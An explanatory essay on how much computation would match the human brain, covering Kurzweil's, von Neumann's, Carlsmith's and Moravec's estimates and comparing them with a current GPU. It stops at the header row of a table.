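# Brain-equivalent computation and whether the brain limits the speed of machine intelligence

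## Kurzweil's claim and the quantities it rests on

Brain-equivalent computation is a rate of computing that would be enough, with the right software, to match what a human brain can do. Mathematicians, neuroscientists and engineers have compared brains with computers since the 1940s, partly to learn how much hardware a machine needs to match people and partly to learn how far it could surpass them. They disagree most about the second question. Some think the brain is a slow, wasteful computer that engineers will far surpass, while others think it is already so close to physical limits that little improvement is possible.

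The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, put the case for a slow brain in a single paragraph. Following it takes a little anatomy. A neuron is a nerve cell. It signals by means of spikes, electrical pulses of about a millisecond that travel along a fibre, the axon, to the junctions with other neurons, which are the synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron slightly more or slightly less likely to fire a spike of its own. Kurzweil's "interneuronal connections" are these synapses, and he places most of the brain's calculation there. His paragraph runs together four claims:

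1. The brain uses "a very inefficient electrochemical digital controlled analog computational process".
2. Each connection performs about 200 calculations per second, which is about ten million times slower than the electronic circuits of 2001.
3. The brain owes its powers to "its extremely parallel organization in three dimensions".
4. Machines that compute in three dimensions, or in other physical media (substrates), will go far beyond it. Kurzweil lists carbon nanotubes, a cubic inch of which he rates at a million brains, along with three-dimensional silicon and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing.

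The paragraph is part of a larger argument about the history of computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found faster than exponential growth. Five technologies had produced this growth in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, climbing steeply and then levelling off, and each time another technology took over. In this account, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was only the fifth "paradigm". Kurzweil expected flat chips to run out of room in the second decade of this century and a sixth paradigm to follow, which he called "massively parallel computing in three dimensions" in *The Singularity*, an interview. He cited the brain as evidence that this would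 work, reasoning that if a medium as slow as nerve tissue gets so far by using the third dimension, a fast medium should get much further. He called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" of human-level ability, with software as the other half.

The claim about inefficiency is the hardest of the four to pin down. Kurzweil supports it by saying that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and has nothing to do with processing information. That is a kind of waste, but an engineer who calls a computer inefficient usually means that it uses too much energy or space per operation. By that measure, the best-known earlier comparison favored the brain.

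### Von Neumann's comparison

John von Neumann, the mathematician who gave his name to the standard design of the digital computer, compared the neuron with the vacuum tube and the early transistor on speed, size and energy. The comparison appears in his unfinished lectures, published after his death as *The Computer and the Brain* (1958).

Von Neumann measured a neuron's speed by the roughly 15 milliseconds it needs after a spike before it can respond normally again. A spike takes only a few ten-thousandths of a second to cross a synapse and set off another spike, but he considered the longer interval the fair measure because he also counted recovery time for tubes and transistors. By this measure, the artificial components were 10^4 to 10^5 times faster. Neurons, however, were smaller and used less power, in each case by a factor of 10^8 to 10^9. He estimated that a neuron uses about a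 billionth of a watt, compared with 5 to 10 watts for a tube and perhaps a tenth of a watt for a transistor. Dividing the neuron's advantage in size or power by its disadvantage in speed, he concluded that nerve tissue performs about ten thousand times as many elementary actions per second as artificial components of the same total volume or power.

Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) gives von Neumann's totals as 10^10 neurons in the brain and 10^4 components in a computer, and his estimate of a neural circuit's precision as only about 1%. From such numbers he concluded that natural systems, which have many slow parts, tend to use them all at once, while computers built from a few fast parts tend to work one step at a time. Paul and Patricia Churchland, the philosophers who introduced the second edition of his book, described the brain as a "massively parallel analog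 machine". Understanding Society objects that von Neumann did recognize the parallelism and treated the neuron as a basically digital device, and his text supports the objection. This matters somewhat for Kurzweil, whose phrase "digital controlled analog" covers both the digital and analog descriptions. But representing a value to 1% precision takes only about seven binary digits, so graded signals alone would not prevent a digital machine from matching the brain.

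Von Neumann qualified his figure of ten thousand because dividing a lead in size by a lag in speed wrongly treats parallel and serial work as interchangeable. Some operations need the results of others, so adding components cannot make them start earlier.

### The brain and a current accelerator

Computer engineers now state computing rates in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Large neural networks run on accelerators, which are chips built to do very many of these operations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. The example here is the Rubin GPU, which its American designer, NVIDIA, lists as in full production.

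| Quantity | Human brain | One Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | 8.6 × 10^10 neurons; 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | 3.36 × 10^11 transistors |
| Rate per element | Spikes: near 20 per second on average, up to about 200 | Clock: 2.38 × 10^9 ticks per second |
| Signal velocity | About 1 to 100 metres per second | Up to about 10^8 metres per second |
| Power | About 20 watts | 1,800 to 2,300 watts |
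| Volume | About 1.3 litres | About 1 cubic centimetre for the two compute dies, without memory, packaging or cooling |
| Memory | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, if a synapse stores one byte | 2.88 × 10^11 bytes |

These figures differ in quality. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), a mathematician's essay, gives the brain's cell count, synapse count and power. Its neuron count comes from a 2009 anatomical study, and the synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten. The spike rates come from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who compared nerve cells with vacuum tubes, and they suggest that Kurzweil's 200 per second is closer to a maximum than to an average. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an industry analysis, reports the chip's clock rate and transistor count. It also explains that the two power figures are settings the chip's owner can choose, the lower for efficiency and the higher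 for speed. The GPU's memory figure comes from NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet. The velocities and the brain's volume are round textbook values, and the volume of the dies is calculated from the largest area that a lithography machine can print. There is no agreed figure for the brain's memory, and one byte per synapse is an assumption made for convenience.

The GPU has about four times as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but the brain has several hundred to several thousand synapses for every transistor. Neither ratio means much by itself, because a transistor is a switch and it takes many of them to multiply two numbers. Counting multiplications gives a better comparison. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin contains 224 processing blocks, each of which can do 32,768 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick on 4-bit numbers, for a total of about 7.3 million steps per tick. Each step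 counts as two operations, so at 2.38 billion ticks per second Rubin can do 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the peak that NVIDIA lists. With 16-bit numbers, the peak falls to 4 × 10^15. NVIDIA also advertises 5 × 10^16, but that figure depends on skipping zeros in the data, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt it will hold in practice.

Kurzweil estimates that the brain has 10^14 connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. One Rubin GPU reaches about the same total with about one ten-millionth as many parallel operations, each running at about ten million times the rate. Kurzweil's ratio of circuit speed to synapse speed has hardly changed since 2001. It is 12 million at Rubin's clock rate of 2.38 billion cycles per second, and the growth in computing since 2001 has come mostly from doing more in parallel. The step from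 NVIDIA's previous generation to Rubin is typical, with peak four-bit throughput rising 3.5-fold and the faster clock contributing a factor of 1.25.

Kurzweil's last claim therefore depends on an unstated premise, that a machine can combine the brain's parallelism with the chip's rate. If each of those 10^14 connections ran ten million times faster and used the same energy per calculation, the brain's 20 watts would become 200 megawatts, in a volume of 1.3 litres. The premise holds only if the energy per calculation can fall nearly as far as the rate rises, or if the machine can occupy more space while its parts still communicate quickly. Electronics also starts without an energy advantage. If one synaptic calculation counts as one four-digit operation, which is generous to the chip, the brain performs 10^15 calculations per joule by Kurzweil's own numbers, and Rubin performs at best 2 ×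 10^13.

### Throughput, serial speed and speed of learning

"Faster than the brain" can mean at least three things. Throughput is the total amount of computation a system completes per second, including everything it does in parallel. Serial speed, the subject of von Neumann's caution, is how fast it completes steps that must follow one another. Learning speed is how quickly it turns experience into skill, measured in either calendar time or the amount of experience used.

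A language model can have a low serial speed even on a chip with very high throughput. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from memory, and NVIDIA describes this phase as limited by the memory system. Rubin's memory holds 288 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's product page gives a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, somewhat below the 22 in the June datasheet. A model that filled the memory and used every parameter for every token would need 15 milliseconds per token on one GPU. That is about 67 tokens per second, with 36 million clock cycles per token. Fifteen milliseconds is also von Neumann's recovery time for a neuron. The match is a coincidence, since a token takes vastly more computation than a spike, but it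 shows that a sequence of steps can run far more slowly than the components that carry it out.

The same pass through the memory can serve many users' texts at once, which multiplies the total throughput but doesn't make any single text arrive sooner. Engineers can speed up a single text by spreading the model over many chips or by designing it to use only part of its parameters for each token. NVIDIA therefore rates its 72-GPU rack by both total tokens per second per megawatt, which run into the millions, and tokens per second for each user, on a scale from 50 to 450.

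Mordecki offers a rough comparison of how people and machines learn. A person meets perhaps 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, while developers train the largest models on the order of 10^13 words or tokens over some months. If training takes three months and childhood lasts twenty years, the machine takes in text at least several hundred thousand times faster than the person and uses ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much of it. The machine therefore reads much faster but learns much less from each word. The true gap in learning per word is smaller, by an amount that is hard to state, because people also learn from sight, touch and conversation, and a large model covers a broader range of subjects than any one reader. The model still learns in less calendar time, but only because the text already exists. Reading faster does not help when experience has to come from events that happen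 at their own pace.

Kurzweil expected that a human-level machine could get a twenty-year education in a few weeks or days and then pass it on to other machines. This copying is a separate, solid advantage that depends on neither the clock rate nor how much experience the original machine needed. His example is a speech recogniser that his team spent years training on thousands of hours of recordings, and that anyone could then download in seconds.

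The writer Jacob Cannell has defended the opposing thesis that evolution has already brought the brain close to the physical limits on what a computer of its size and power can do. If so, machines have little room to surpass it, however fast their individual switches are.

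## Estimating brain computation by counting synaptic events

How far machines could surpass the brain depends on how much the brain computes, and no instrument measures that. Most people who have put a number on it have counted synaptic events instead. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. If every event contributes about the same small amount of computation, then

FLOP/s = number of synapses × events per synapse per second × FLOP per event.

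Neurons do not add and multiply floating-point numbers, so the last factor is the number of operations a computer would need to reproduce what a synaptic event contributes to the brain's performance.

Kurzweil used this kind of count to reach his total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections. He called the total "conservatively high" and did not think an error in it would matter much. He estimated that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, so a thousandfold error would shift a forecast by only ten years. The same error would matter more for his claim that a cubic inch of nanotubes could match a million brains, since the correct number could be a thousand or a billion.

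The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a much more detailed count in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI systems might match people, and consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He used ranges where Kurzweil had used single values.

| Input | Kurzweil | Carlsmith, low end | Carlsmith, high end |
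|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Events per synapse per second | 200 | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per event | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Total per second | 2 × 10^16 | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Kurzweil's total falls inside Carlsmith's range only because two differences between the estimates offset each other. Carlsmith uses lower firing rates, which would give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s with Kurzweil's 10^14 synapses and one operation per event, or 200 to 2,000 times less than Kurzweil's figure. But Carlsmith also allows for up to ten times as many synapses and a hundred times as much computation per event, which raises the top of his range above Kurzweil's total.

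Many other estimates use the same method. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second and got 10^16 operations per second. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark used 10^15 connections and one spike per second and got 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found published figures of this kind from 10^12 to 10^17, and he warns against treating their rough agreement as confirmation. The estimates share a method, so an error in it would affect all of them.

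### How often neurons fire

Kurzweil's own reasoning confirms that 200 events per second is a maximum rather than an average. In a 2005 book, he derived about the same rate from a "reset time" of five milliseconds, the interval before a connection can act again. A connection can therefore act at most 200 times per second, and only if the neuron fires without pause.

In slices of human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, researchers have driven one type of neuron to more than 300 spikes per second. In living animals, however, most recorded rates fall between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. The true average may be lower still, because electrodes pick up active cells more easily than quiet ones. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire too seldom for ordinary recordings to detect.

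Energy use provides a separate check on estimates of the average firing rate. After each spike, a neuron has to pump ions back across its membrane, which uses energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie (2003) calculated that the brain's energy supply could support an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each cortical neuron. When he chose every parameter to underestimate the energy used per spike, the average rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. McCulloch's old average of about 20 is therefore too high as well, and Kurzweil's 200 is impossible as an average.

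Carlsmith gives this metabolic evidence the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Some of the experts he consulted preferred rates up to 10, which would raise the top of his range to 10^18 FLOP/s. Lennie's estimate would have to be off by a factor of 10 to 100 for rates that high to be correct.

### What one event costs

The simplest estimate is one FLOP per synaptic event. Each synapse has a weight, a number representing how much an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. To model the event, a computer adds the weight to the voltage. The addition does not need much precision. Estimates of the information that a synapse's strength can hold range from less than one bit to about five bits, and the voltage is probably meaningful to six or seven bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

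A synapse does more than a single addition. Its effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and inputs that overlap in time reinforce each other. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOP for this time course, 1 for multiplying by the weight and at least 10 for learning. Synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any signaling chemical can range from below 10% to above 90% across synapses. Generating random numbers of this kind takes little computation, though at least one of Carlsmith's experts considered it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in a more elaborate way. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per event covers Sarpeshkar's allowance with some margin.

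The formula also leaves something out. Besides adding up a neuron's inputs, a simulation has to work out whether the neuron fires. This looks negligible at first, because there are thousands of synapses for every neuron. But a synapse handles perhaps one spike per second, whereas a simulation may have to update the neuron's state a thousand times per second or more, and the two ratios roughly cancel. The cost then depends on how elaborate the neuron model is:

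- A bare threshold rule, applied every 10 milliseconds, comes to about 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.
- A pair of equations by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces the known firing patterns of cortical cells, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s in all.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of how ions flow through a neuron's membrane, take 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s.

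Carlsmith thinks modeling firing decisions doesn't require the full detail of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, so he estimates that they add 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to the figure for synapses. His main evidence is that simpler models predict real spikes fairly well. In one review, they correctly predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. Most such tests are limited, however, because experimenters inject current directly into the cell body of a neuron in a dish, bypassing the branches where most of its inputs normally arrive.

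### Computation in dendrites

Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, process signals as well as pass them along. Nearby inputs can amplify or block one another, and a dendrite can produce its own local spikes. One group recording from living animals found that dendritic spikes were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body.

The strongest evidence that a single neuron may take a lot of computation to imitate comes from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, who circulated their results in 2020 and published them in a journal in 2021. They fed random patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer simulation of one large pyramidal cell, then trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the cell's voltage and whether it would spike. Small networks failed, but a network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide, accounted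 for 94.6% of the variation in voltage and distinguished moments with a spike from moments without one almost perfectly.

They then removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. These receptors are channels that stay open for a relatively long time and pass more current when the surrounding membrane is already active. With them removed, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the cell. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the NMDA currents rather than from biological detail in general.

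Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network would need. The first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps into 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps. The other six layers take 3.4 million. The total rounds up to 10 million steps for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, counting each step as two operations. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 20,000 times the top of his range.

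There are good reasons to doubt that total. Beniaguev and his colleagues describe their network as an upper bound and expect that someone could find a smaller one. They also trained it to reproduce a simulation to the millisecond, and nobody knows whether the brain needs that precision. The scaling also inflates the total, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, with only about four short dendrites each, rather than large pyramidal cells. More fundamentally, the computation needed to predict a system is a poor guide to what the system can compute. A hurricane, for example, cannot do the work of the supercomputer needed to forecast it.

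Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed an experiment that would bear on this last point. They suggested training a real pyramidal cell to do something their network could do, such as classify handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Carlsmith, was very skeptical that a single neuron could do this.

Dario Amodei, then also an adviser to the foundation, offered a general argument for a lower estimate. Dendrites branch like a tree, and a tree cannot have more junctions than tips. If each junction sums its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear operation, there cannot be more of these operations than synapses. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per nonlinear operation, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no dendrites needs 1,010 FLOPs per update. With ten dendritic branches that each process 100 inputs, it needs 1,120. Even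 with one nonlinear operation for every input, the total rises only about elevenfold.

The argument works if the computer processes every input at every time step. It is much weaker for a count of synaptic events, because a synapse adds nothing to the total while no spike arrives. If the dendritic rules still need updating every millisecond, a few hundred of them per neuron could multiply the total by a hundred or more. Carlsmith acknowledges this and regards dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

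### Learning, glia and the timing of spikes

Learning adds to the count because experience changes the synapses. In classic models named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, activity on both sides of a synapse strengthens or weakens it, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, takes about twice as much computation as running the network without learning. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi (2016) gives each synapse several internal variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not erase old ones. It might take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse.

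All of these fit within 100 FLOP per event, and the slower forms of learning add little. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of the small spines that carry synapses appear or disappear in two weeks. The low estimate depends on the assumption that learning happens mainly at synapses. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which are far more numerous, and in that case the estimate would have to be higher. Nobody yet knows how the brain learns, so the models show only how much computation some possible mechanisms would require.

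Glia, the other main type of brain cell, are a weaker reason to raise the estimate. Biologists long thought that glia only supported neurons, but some clearly help process information. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes track how often the animal's efforts fail and eventually make it give up. But there is only about one glial cell per neuron, not ten as textbooks used to say, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Even if each glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would at most roughly double, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

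The timing of spikes could matter much more. A simulation can use long time steps if only the average firing rate carries information, but it needs short ones if the exact time of each spike matters. Barn owls locate sounds with neurons that are precise to a millisecond or better, so exact timing matters in at least some circuits. A simulation that updates every synapse once per millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update.

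Thought probably doesn't depend on the exact sequence of spikes throughout the brain. Izhikevich and the biologist Gerald Edelman found that changing one spike among millions in a large simulated network reorganized all of its activity within half a second. Real neurons constantly misfire and fire late because of random molecular motion, yet people still think without trouble. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many circuits but not in all.

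### Reasons for a lower figure

Even a perfect count of the brain's operations would not give the minimum number a machine needs. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his longer study, lists several reasons to think the brain's design is wasteful in this sense. One is redundancy. When the activity of many neurons rises and falls together, a few numbers can describe the whole group, so a model that follows every cell repeats the same work many times. Another is noise, because a brain built from unreliable parts has to spread each signal over many of them, whereas a digital machine can compute the result once.

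The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers do not share. It had to be made of cells and grow from a limited set of genes, and each change had to build on the existing design. Some of the brain's machinery may exist only to get around these constraints.

Some small nervous systems perform tasks that a machine could perform without copying their details. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that drive its muscles. In simulations of more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this type of circuit, very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produced nearly the same rhythm, so a machine that had to generate the rhythm would not need to copy any particular combination. In locusts, a single neuron helps the animal escape from approaching objects. Biologists think its dendrites and cell body use logarithms to multiply,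 which a computer can do directly. Both examples have limits. For instance, Eve Marder, an expert on the crab circuit, notes that most models of it cannot reproduce its smooth transitions from one rhythm to another.

The same counting method also gives inflated results for computers. Counting one operation per transistor per clock tick gives the Rubin GPU 8 × 10^20 operations per second, more than 20,000 times its peak rate on 4-bit numbers. The count is too high because many transistors are idle at any given tick and each multiplication needs many of them. Synaptic events may be more like multiplications than like transistors switching, but nobody has shown that they are.

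Carlsmith finds these arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones. He adds that the comparison is slightly unfair, because it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary.

### How the total grows with the level of detail

Much of the disagreement is about what a model of the brain must include. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the options in a 2008 report on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a particular person's brain into a computer. The table combines some of their figures, as Carlsmith reports them, with his own estimates for different neuron models.

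| What the model represents | FLOP/s for a whole brain | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Ion flows in each neuron, without dendrites | 10^17 | Carlsmith |
| Networks of individually spiking neurons | 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| A seven-layer artificial network for each neuron | 10^21 | Carlsmith |
| Electrical activity along every dendrite | 10^24, very roughly | Carlsmith |
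| Chemical processes of metabolism | 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Random behavior of single molecules | 10^43 | Sandberg and Bostrom |

In the second and third rows, the model of ion flows has a lower total than the network of simple spiking cells, even though it includes more biology, because the two estimates count different things. Carlsmith's figure covers only the neurons, while Sandberg and Bostrom appear to count computation for every synapse at every time step. This difference affects the total more than the difference in biological detail.

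In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the necessary detail lay somewhere between spiking networks and metabolism, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. That is far above Carlsmith's range, but it is an estimate for copying a particular person's memories and character, which requires preserving whatever physical details encode them. A machine can match human ability without preserving those details, as long as its results are equally good. The participants were also not a random sample of neuroscientists.

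Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2015 that even the brain's ordinary work requires about 10^21 FLOP/s. He treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, the type then dominant in image recognition, with the dendrites acting as its filters. Nearly all of his total comes from the cerebellum, whose Purkinje cells may have 100,000 synapses each. He considered the result a lower bound because it left out glia, gene regulation and protein signaling inside cells.

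The evidence on energy counts against Dettmers's claim that neurons typically fire 50 to 1,000 times per second. His choice of convolution is also open to question. He preferred it to methods that simulate the same electrical currents with less computation because engineers know how to train convolutional networks, so part of the computation he counts comes from his method rather than from the neuron. Doctors have also described people born without a cerebellum who move and speak with some difficulty but otherwise lead fairly ordinary lives, which would be surprising if nearly all of the brain's useful computation took place there. His list of omissions is still a fair reminder of how much biology the simple count ignores, although slow processes such as gene regulation would have to be extremely complex to add much computation per second.

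Others look for computation at an even smaller scale, in microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. The physicist Jack Tuszynski (2006) counted the possible states of their building blocks and arrived at 10^21 FLOP/s. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that conscious thought depends on quantum superpositions in microtubules, in which a protein is in two states at once. If they are right, FLOP/s may be the wrong unit, because an ordinary computer can need an enormous number of steps to simulate a quantum one.

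Tegmark's reply is based on decoherence, the process by which contact with surrounding matter destroys a superposition. He calculated that superpositions in the warm, wet interior of a neuron would last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds. Neurons operate on scales of a thousandth to a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues objected that Tegmark had modeled the wrong kind of superposition, and their own calculation gave 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. That is still too short, so they also had to assume mechanisms that shield the microtubules from their surroundings. Carlsmith leaves quantum proposals out of his estimate and assumes that ordinary computers can in principle do whatever the brain does.

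### Carlsmith's conclusion and the figures in use now

Carlsmith concludes that, more likely than not, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. The first figure is also the middle of his counting range on a logarithmic scale. The second is based partly on a bound of about 10^21 FLOP/s derived from the brain's energy use. He also considered estimates that scale up from the retina, but gave them less weight.

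Both statements express Carlsmith's personal confidence, not a measured frequency. He is not a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned toward lower figures. Both statements assume that someone has already written or trained the right software, and that the machine has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how little neuroscientists can yet confirm. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computing power does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

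The figures in circulation in 2025 and 2026 come largely from this older work. A copy of Kurzweil's essay on his website, dated January 2025, still gives 2 × 10^16. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still publishes Carlsmith's report, with a note that some of it may be out of date. Mordecki's 2026 essay uses the same range of synapse counts as Carlsmith's report and takes its neuron count from the same anatomical study.

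The comparisons with current hardware are new calculations based on those published estimates and manufacturers' specifications. A Rubin GPU has a 16-bit peak of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, a quarter of one GPU would match Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, 25 GPUs would match the top of his counting range, 10^17 FLOP/s, and 250,000 would reach 10^21 FLOP/s.

Comparing memory instead of computation gives a different answer. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill the memory of roughly 350 to 3,500 Rubin GPUs. When Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, storing the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the network's connections at every time step.

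## Estimating brain computation from tasks that machines perform

Anyone who counts synaptic events has to decide which details of the biology matter, and neuroscientists cannot yet settle that. Another way to estimate the brain's computation starts from a task. The investigator finds a piece of the brain whose job a computer program already does, measures how much computing the program uses, and scales up by size:

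FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s of the program × (size of the whole brain ÷ size of the piece).

Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It can give a much lower figure than a count of synaptic events, since a program may need less computation than the cells to do the same task. The method assumes that the program does everything the piece of brain does, and that the rest of the brain computes about as much for its size.

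### Moravec's retina

The best-known use of the method concerns the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, compared with vision programs for robots. The retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre belongs to one ganglion cell, which reports how the light in a small patch of the image varies across space or over time. Moravec treats each report as the detection of an edge or a movement. His calculation runs as follows:

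1. The retina makes a million detections for each image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so it needs 10^8 for a whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images per second, which comes to 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 10^14 instructions per second.

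An instruction is one basic step of a general-purpose processor, and for estimates this rough it can stand for one FLOP.

The total allows each of the brain's neurons about 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He has in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each cell.

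Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls how his estimate of the brain's computation grew over the years. In the early 1970s, he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s, he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s, he scaled up from the retina by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger, and got 10^14.

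The change assumes that a large neuron does more computing than a small one. Moravec argued that evolution could have used the same energy and material to build more small neurons, so a large neuron must do enough extra computing to justify its size. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the report on whole brain emulation, objected that the two tissues differ too much in structure to be compared by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

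The ratios of brain to retina by neuron count and by weight are both uncertain. With 100 billion neurons in the brain and 100 million in the retina, the ratio is 1,000, which would give an estimate of 10^12. Moravec's 10^13 implies a ratio of 10,000, which fits better if the retina's light-sensitive cells are left out. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, so the brain may be only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec raised his estimate of the instructions needed for a detection to "a few hundred" and called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

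In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) used chess to cross-check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special-purpose chips that Moravec rated at 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his figure for a human brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one-third or one-three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

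The estimate depends heavily on the choice of task. Moravec rates people's general ability to calculate at below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, so calibrating on arithmetic would have rated the brain below a pocket calculator. The retina is a much better choice because evolution shaped it for something close to what the program does.

### The cost of a fuller model of the retina

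Moravec's 100 instructions cover only edge and motion detection. The retina also adapts to a huge range of light levels, anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and helps suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another.

Since his estimate, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells directly. Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) built a three-layer network for salamander cells. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) reconstructs a later version of the network, which takes 40 consecutive frames of 50 × 50 pixels as input. On natural scenes, the original network's predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' responses. The cells don't respond identically each time they see the same scene, and their own reliability is about 0.8.

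This network takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of one cell's output. Most of that computation is in the first layer, which many cells can share, so the computation per cell falls as the network predicts more cells together. With the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the network needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. With 2,500 cells, one for every pixel of the input, it needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith uses the lower figure, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells, while the higher figure would give 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

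Eleanor Batty and colleagues (2017) worked with primate cells, which are probably closer to human ones. Their two-layer network carries information from one time step to the next and captured about 80% of the variation that a model could in principle explain. It uses about 10^5 FLOP per 0.83-millisecond step, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. If every ganglion cell needs its own copy, simulating the retina would take 10^14 FLOP/s, a hundred thousand times Moravec's figure.

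Carlsmith scaled all three estimates up to the whole brain.

| Retina model | Retina alone | Whole brain, by neurons | Whole brain, by volume | Whole brain, by synapses |
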